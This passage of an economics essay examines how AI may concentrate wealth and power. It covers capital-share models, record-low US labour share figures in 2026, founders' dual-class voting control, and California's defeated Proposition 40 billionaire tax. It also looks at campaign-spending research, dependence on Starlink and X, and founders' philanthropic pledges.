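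If that is right, the founders of AI laboratories may eventually matter less to wealth inequality than the owners of data centres, chip factories and robots. If the distribution of each kind of capital stays the same, as Growiec and colleagues assume, inequality could jump at first and then partly fall back as income moves from software to hardware. They also find that if some essential tasks still require people, AI software's share of income goes to zero, but human workers keep a substantial share because they are the bottleneck.

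Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or taxing capital to pay everyone an income. Both reduce income inequality in their model, but only a stake in capital makes ownership more equal. People would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or the rich could soon buy them up.

They also consider a future in which AI systems own part of the capital. The AI-owned share then grows towards 100%. Inequality among people may fall, because the human economy hardly grows and most of the new wealth belongs to AI systems. This is close to the outcome that Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel overlooked.

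Ownership can be concentrated between countries as well as within them. Wossnig simulates a country, such as Britain, that uses AI belonging to foreign companies. Even if the licence fees stay at about an eighth of the country's output, foreign owners eventually hold about 70% of its capital, because they keep reinvesting what they earn there. Wealth within such a country could look fairly equal while its people as a group owned less and less. A national tax on residents' wealth wouldn't reach the foreign owners. Of the taxes Wossnig compares, only those on payments sent abroad or on AI revenue earned in the country capture much of this income. The simulation makes many simplifying assumptions, such as valuing companies at what their capital cost, and it isn't a forecast for Britain.

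### Workers' share in 2026

The American labour share has been falling to record lows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.8% of output for the last quarter of 2025. It was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Quartz (2026). By the second quarter it was down to 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The drop of one percentage point since the end of 2025 leaves workers with nearly 2% less than they would have had at the old share.

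Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The 49.6% figure isn't directly comparable with the 52.8%, which covers only businesses outside farming.

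These figures are consistent with AI replacing workers, but they don't show that it has. The capital share rose by 8.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2014, long before the current AI boom. If AI were already doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should also be growing unusually fast. But Quartz reports that it has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was also 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

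Output has grown faster than hours worked in recent quarters. In the second quarter of 2026, output rose by 1.7% while hours rose by only 0.3%. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, says this gap may be a structural shift but names AI as only one possible cause, alongside greater efficiency and better use of existing staff.

Research on jobs and pay is mixed too. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews studies that found job losses where American employers adopted AI, but job growth in European occupations more exposed to it. Another study found that workers took up chatbots quickly, with little effect on their earnings or hours in the first years. All of this research covers AI systems much weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to how the newest ones will affect jobs and pay.

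AI can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers, because profits from selling chips count as income from capital. Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter was equivalent to $310 billion a year, or roughly 1% of American national income, and its profit had doubled in a year. Even if only part of that counts as American income, it is large compared with a one-percentage-point fall in the labour share. Some of the recent fall may therefore be due to the rush to build AI, and that part could reverse if competition or weaker demand lowered chip prices.

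## Do the owners of AI and platform companies gain political power?

Wealth from AI affects people who own no shares if its owners can turn it into power over them. An owner may control a company and decide what it builds, or influence what governments do. The owner's company may also run a service that other firms, and even armies, can't easily do without. A fortune doesn't automatically bring all of this. Jensen Huang, for example, became one of the richest people in the world with a stake in Nvidia far too small to control it.

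### Ten votes a share

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. At most companies each share carries one vote, but many technology founders keep special shares that carry ten. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, then:

$$\text{founder's share of the votes} = \frac{10s}{10s + (1 - s)}$$

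Mark Zuckerberg has 13% of Meta's shares and 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a 13% stake gives the founder 1.3/(1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. With the same voting rights, a founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority.

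| Company | Founder | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 36% | 82.4% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 60% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly 11% together | Just over half together |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Just under 4% | Just under 4% |

The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gives Musk's widely reported stake in SpaceX as 42% and, citing the company's April filing, his share of the votes as 79%. About a fifth of the shares he votes are unvested, and he may never get to keep them.

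In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, objected to another rule, which lets holders of the ten-vote shares choose 51% of the directors for as long as a single such share exists (CII, 2026). Musk held 93.6% of those shares before the offering, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Two Things SpaceX Just Admitted Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). He could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board, provided he kept more ten-vote shares than all the other holders together.

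Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of SpaceX's ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he would have to vote against himself. At Tesla, by contrast, he asked in 2024 for about 25% of the votes, which he described as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

Defenders of such shares argue that founders need protection from investors who want quick profits, and that buyers know the terms. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) offers some support, finding that American companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that the advantage disappeared after about six to nine years. Investors seem to value a founder's control less over time. Investors' consent also doesn't settle whether the arrangement is good for workers, users or citizens, who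 never agreed to it.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, appoints the company's board. When the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he had no shares to vote. He returned within five days because nearly all the staff were loyal to him and threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the company couldn't replace them.

Anthropic's seven founders each own about 2% of the company. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust and gave its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a majority of the company's directors over time. A large enough majority of shareholders can change these arrangements without the trustees' consent, which makes the trust a weaker check. Still, neither laboratory gives one person anything like Musk's legal control of SpaceX.

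### California's tax on billionaires

Influence over government is harder to measure than shareholder votes, but a California ballot measure in November 2026 offers one case. A healthcare workers' union put Proposition 40 on the ballot. It would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, mainly to pay for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.9% to 47.1% in the count of 9 November, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

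The main committee opposing Proposition 40 raised more than $333 million, and opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. The committee also backed two rival measures. If either had won more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, courts could have blocked the tax even if a majority had approved it.

Proposition 41 would have added rules for special taxes, including a state audit before some tax measures could go on the ballot. Voters rejected it, according to KGTV's *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports* (2026). Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on personal property such as shares. It led by 2.6 percentage points on 13 November, with about 96% of votes counted, and the Associated Press said it was set to pass, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

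Brin's spending could have made financial sense even if it had little chance of deciding the vote. By Forbes' March 2026 figures, 5% of his fortune was $11.9 billion. Spending $100 million to avoid that tax would be worthwhile if it lowered his chance of having to pay by just under one percentage point. Brin had begun to move out of California before the cutoff date, however, so he might have owed nothing. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) reports that the opponents together spent nearly $400 million to defeat a tax that forecasters expected to raise between $30 billion and $100 billion. The amount spent therefore shows how much the opponents had to lose, but it doesn't measure how many voters they persuaded.

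About 315,000 people, or 2.9% of those who voted on the measure, would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. In an October poll, 45% of registered voters were in favour, 43% were against and 12% were undecided. If nobody else changed their mind, about ten of those 12 percentage points went to the opponents. That could be because the opponents' advertising worked, or because people who are unsure about a new tax tend to vote no.

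Voters had other reasons to reject the measure. *California's Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Rifts Among Labor Unions* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it and that the sponsoring union's own parent organisation stayed neutral. *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) places the result in a long history of Californians voting against higher taxes. But the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to *Tax the rich — sometimes* (LAist, 2026), so that history doesn't fully explain the result, and they were evidently willing to tax the rich in other ways. The failure of Proposition 41 also shows that the billionaires' committee couldn't get voters to approve everything it backed.

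The fiscal forecasts conflicted too. The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. A Hoover Institution paper estimated that it would raise $30 billion, but produce a net loss of $38.9 billion after subtracting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. Those two figures imply lost income tax with a present value of $68.9 billion. With an 8% discount rate and 3% growth, that is $3.4 billion a year, slightly more than the $3.2 billion that all of California's billionaires pay in state income tax, according to a study co-written by one of the measure's drafters. The state's Legislative Analyst expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year, which has a present value of less than $20 billion on the same assumptions. The Hoover forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, though a lower discount rate would make it more plausible. A voter who followed the debate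 could still reasonably have doubted that the state would gain.

### Leaving, blocking and keeping control

Newsom's opposition partly reflects the billionaires' power. He warned that the tax would drive the richest residents away, and some were already leaving. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* counts at least six billionaires who publicly left before the cutoff date, including Brin and Page, and estimates that they took $536 billion, or nearly 30% of the tax base, with them. People who can move that much taxable wealth to another state can influence a governor without donating to any campaign. They have much less of this power over a national government, especially one that taxes its citizens wherever they live, as the United States does. Newsom favours a federal minimum tax on the very rich instead.

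Money also affected the contest before anyone voted. According to Kiernan, the rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures, leaving little to answer the opponents' advertising. The opponents told voters the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts, although Proposition 40 exempted pensions and most such accounts.

California billionaires defeated the wealth tax in Proposition 40 and gained lasting protection from Proposition 42, which bans such taxes unless the state constitution is changed again. Billionaires provided $159 million for Proposition 42, and Newsom endorsed it, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Proposition 40 would also have amended the constitution, so campaigners who collect signatures face much the same task as before. The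 ban matters more to state legislators, who can no longer pass a differently written wealth tax themselves. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

Some founders also feared that a wealth tax would weaken their control of their companies. In October Meta disclosed a deal in which Zuckerberg promised to stay in California for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances. In return, he would receive non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax. Even without those shares, the tax would have posed little threat to his control. Selling 5% of his stake would have reduced his share of the votes from 60% to about 58.5%. Ignoring income tax on the sales, it would take seven such taxes for him to lose his majority.

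Founders of private companies had more reason to worry. Under the measure, published in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, officials would presume that a person's share of a private company was at least as large as their share of its votes. A founder with 13% of a $100 billion company and 60% of its votes would face a presumed tax bill of $3 billion instead of $650 million, and would need an appraisal and strong evidence to lower it.

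### Does political spending work?

It is hard to tell from election results whether spending wins votes, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win anyway. The economist Steven Levitt addressed this problem in a 1994 study of congressional elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that spending more made very little difference.

Ballot measures may be easier to influence than general elections between candidates. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of a campaign's effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero, but they found effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

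Rogers and Middleton (2015) tested this directly in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* In Oregon in 2008, they randomly chose which areas would receive a political group's mail about that year's measures, so a measure's popularity can't explain why areas that received the mail voted differently. Their results suggest that two measures would have passed if the group hadn't campaigned against them. The opponents of Proposition 40 needed to change only 2.9% of votes, so their campaign may well have been decisive, but nobody ran a similar experiment in California.

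Lobbying can be profitable even when it rarely succeeds. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) found that energy companies' lobbying had only a very small effect on whether Congress passed a policy, but earned an average return of over 130%. For example, if $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of a policy worth $2.3 billion by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gain is $2.3 million.

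*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a broader study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, covered 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. It found that the views of people with average incomes had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while the views of richer people and organised interest groups had a substantial one. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about 90% of the policies, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. The study defined the rich as people around the 90th percentile of income, so it is weak evidence about billionaires.

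AI companies and their investors spent heavily on opposing sides ahead of the 2026 elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Opposing donations partly cancel out, but they may still make politicians cautious. A candidate who knows that a group could spend $10 million against them might drop a proposal before anyone has spent anything, and that influence would not appear in campaign spending records.

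Money didn't protect the industry from local voters. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which residents can judge for themselves. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies get their way most often on technical questions the public ignores, and lose much of that advantage once voters care. The data centre votes fit this pattern. If he is right, highly publicised contests are likely to understate the owners' influence.

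Political involvement can also hurt a company. One that depends on government contracts can gain from its founder's friendship with a president, but it can suffer if they fall out. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then led a federal cost-cutting effort known as DOGE. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus describes his outside activities as a risk to its government business.

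### Services that others depend on

Musk also has power that doesn't depend on elections. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries in early 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Ukraine's army relied on it after Russia invaded in 2022. That year Musk refused a request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, because he didn't want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. Even people who think he was right may find it strange that a private citizen made the decision.

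A supplier's power depends on how easily its customers can go elsewhere. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, even though SpaceX has competing AI models, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is about 22% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. The payments also total $15 billion a year, or 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025, so cutting Anthropic off would hurt SpaceX too, which gives Anthropic leverage that a Ukrainian unit did not have over Musk in 2022.

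SpaceX now also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter, whose ranking system selects the posts people see. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions, but those who switched away from it didn't move back, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no clear effect on political attitudes. Ranking may still have influenced those attitudes, because its effects may persist after it is removed. The X experiment suggests that an owner could change users' politics, though neither study shows that an owner tried to.

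Governments can resist this kind of power. In 2024 Brazil's supreme court blocked X and froze Starlink's bank accounts after X refused to obey its orders. In the United States, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court voted two to one in September 2026 to uphold that decision, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Anthropic, a company worth around a trillion dollars, couldn't set conditions for a single powerful customer. But the Pentagon acted partly because it took the company's power seriously. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to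 influence its models was a security risk, and the appeals court accepted that argument.

### Does giving money away give up power?

Some owners of AI companies worry about their own wealth and power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a January 2026 essay of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", Fortune reports. He expects AI to create personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and to give their owners too much political influence. In February he said that power in AI had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune. In the essay, he also argues for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and tells billionaires that supporting it is in their own interest (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

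All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When they announced this, Forbes estimated each fortune at about $3.7 billion, so the pledge covered about $21 billion. At Anthropic's November valuation of $1.18 trillion, a 2% stake was worth $23.6 billion, and 80% of seven such stakes comes to $132 billion. Each founder would still have $4.7 billion, far more than the limit on wealth that Ingrid Robeyns proposes. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that Amodei calls the view that philanthropy is inevitably fraudulent or useless "cynical and nihilistic", but even useful giving can leave the giver with a great deal of power.

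How much power founders give up by donating shares depends on who controls the money and the shares afterwards. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and gives away 80% of them. If the recipients get ordinary one-vote shares and make their own decisions, the founder's share of the votes drops from 60% to 21%. If the shares keep their ten votes and go to an organisation the founder runs, the founder still controls 60% of the votes. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, chose something close to the second arrangement in 2015, when they pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to causes through a company they control.

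Donated money can also buy influence directly. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that American companies' foundations gave more to charities in a politician's district when that politician joined a committee that mattered to the company. It estimated that about 6% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount more than twice what companies' political committees gave to candidates. Founders who fund policy institutes may gain more influence over government than their shares gave them, whereas those who send cash to poor families give up most of the power that came with the money.

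The political theorist Rob Reich (not the former labour secretary) argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations exercise public power without answering to voters, while the public pays part of the cost through tax deductions. His criticism applies whether the cause is good or bad. But independence from voters can also let foundations support unpopular research or groups that challenge the government, which elected officials may be unwilling to fund.

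A founder who gives money away usually chooses who receives it, whereas elected officials decide how to spend the same amount paid in tax. Under Proposition 40, charitable pledges made after 15 October 2025 would not have reduced taxable wealth. A Californian founder with $3.7 billion who pledged 80% of it after that date would still have owed 5% of the full amount, or $185 million.
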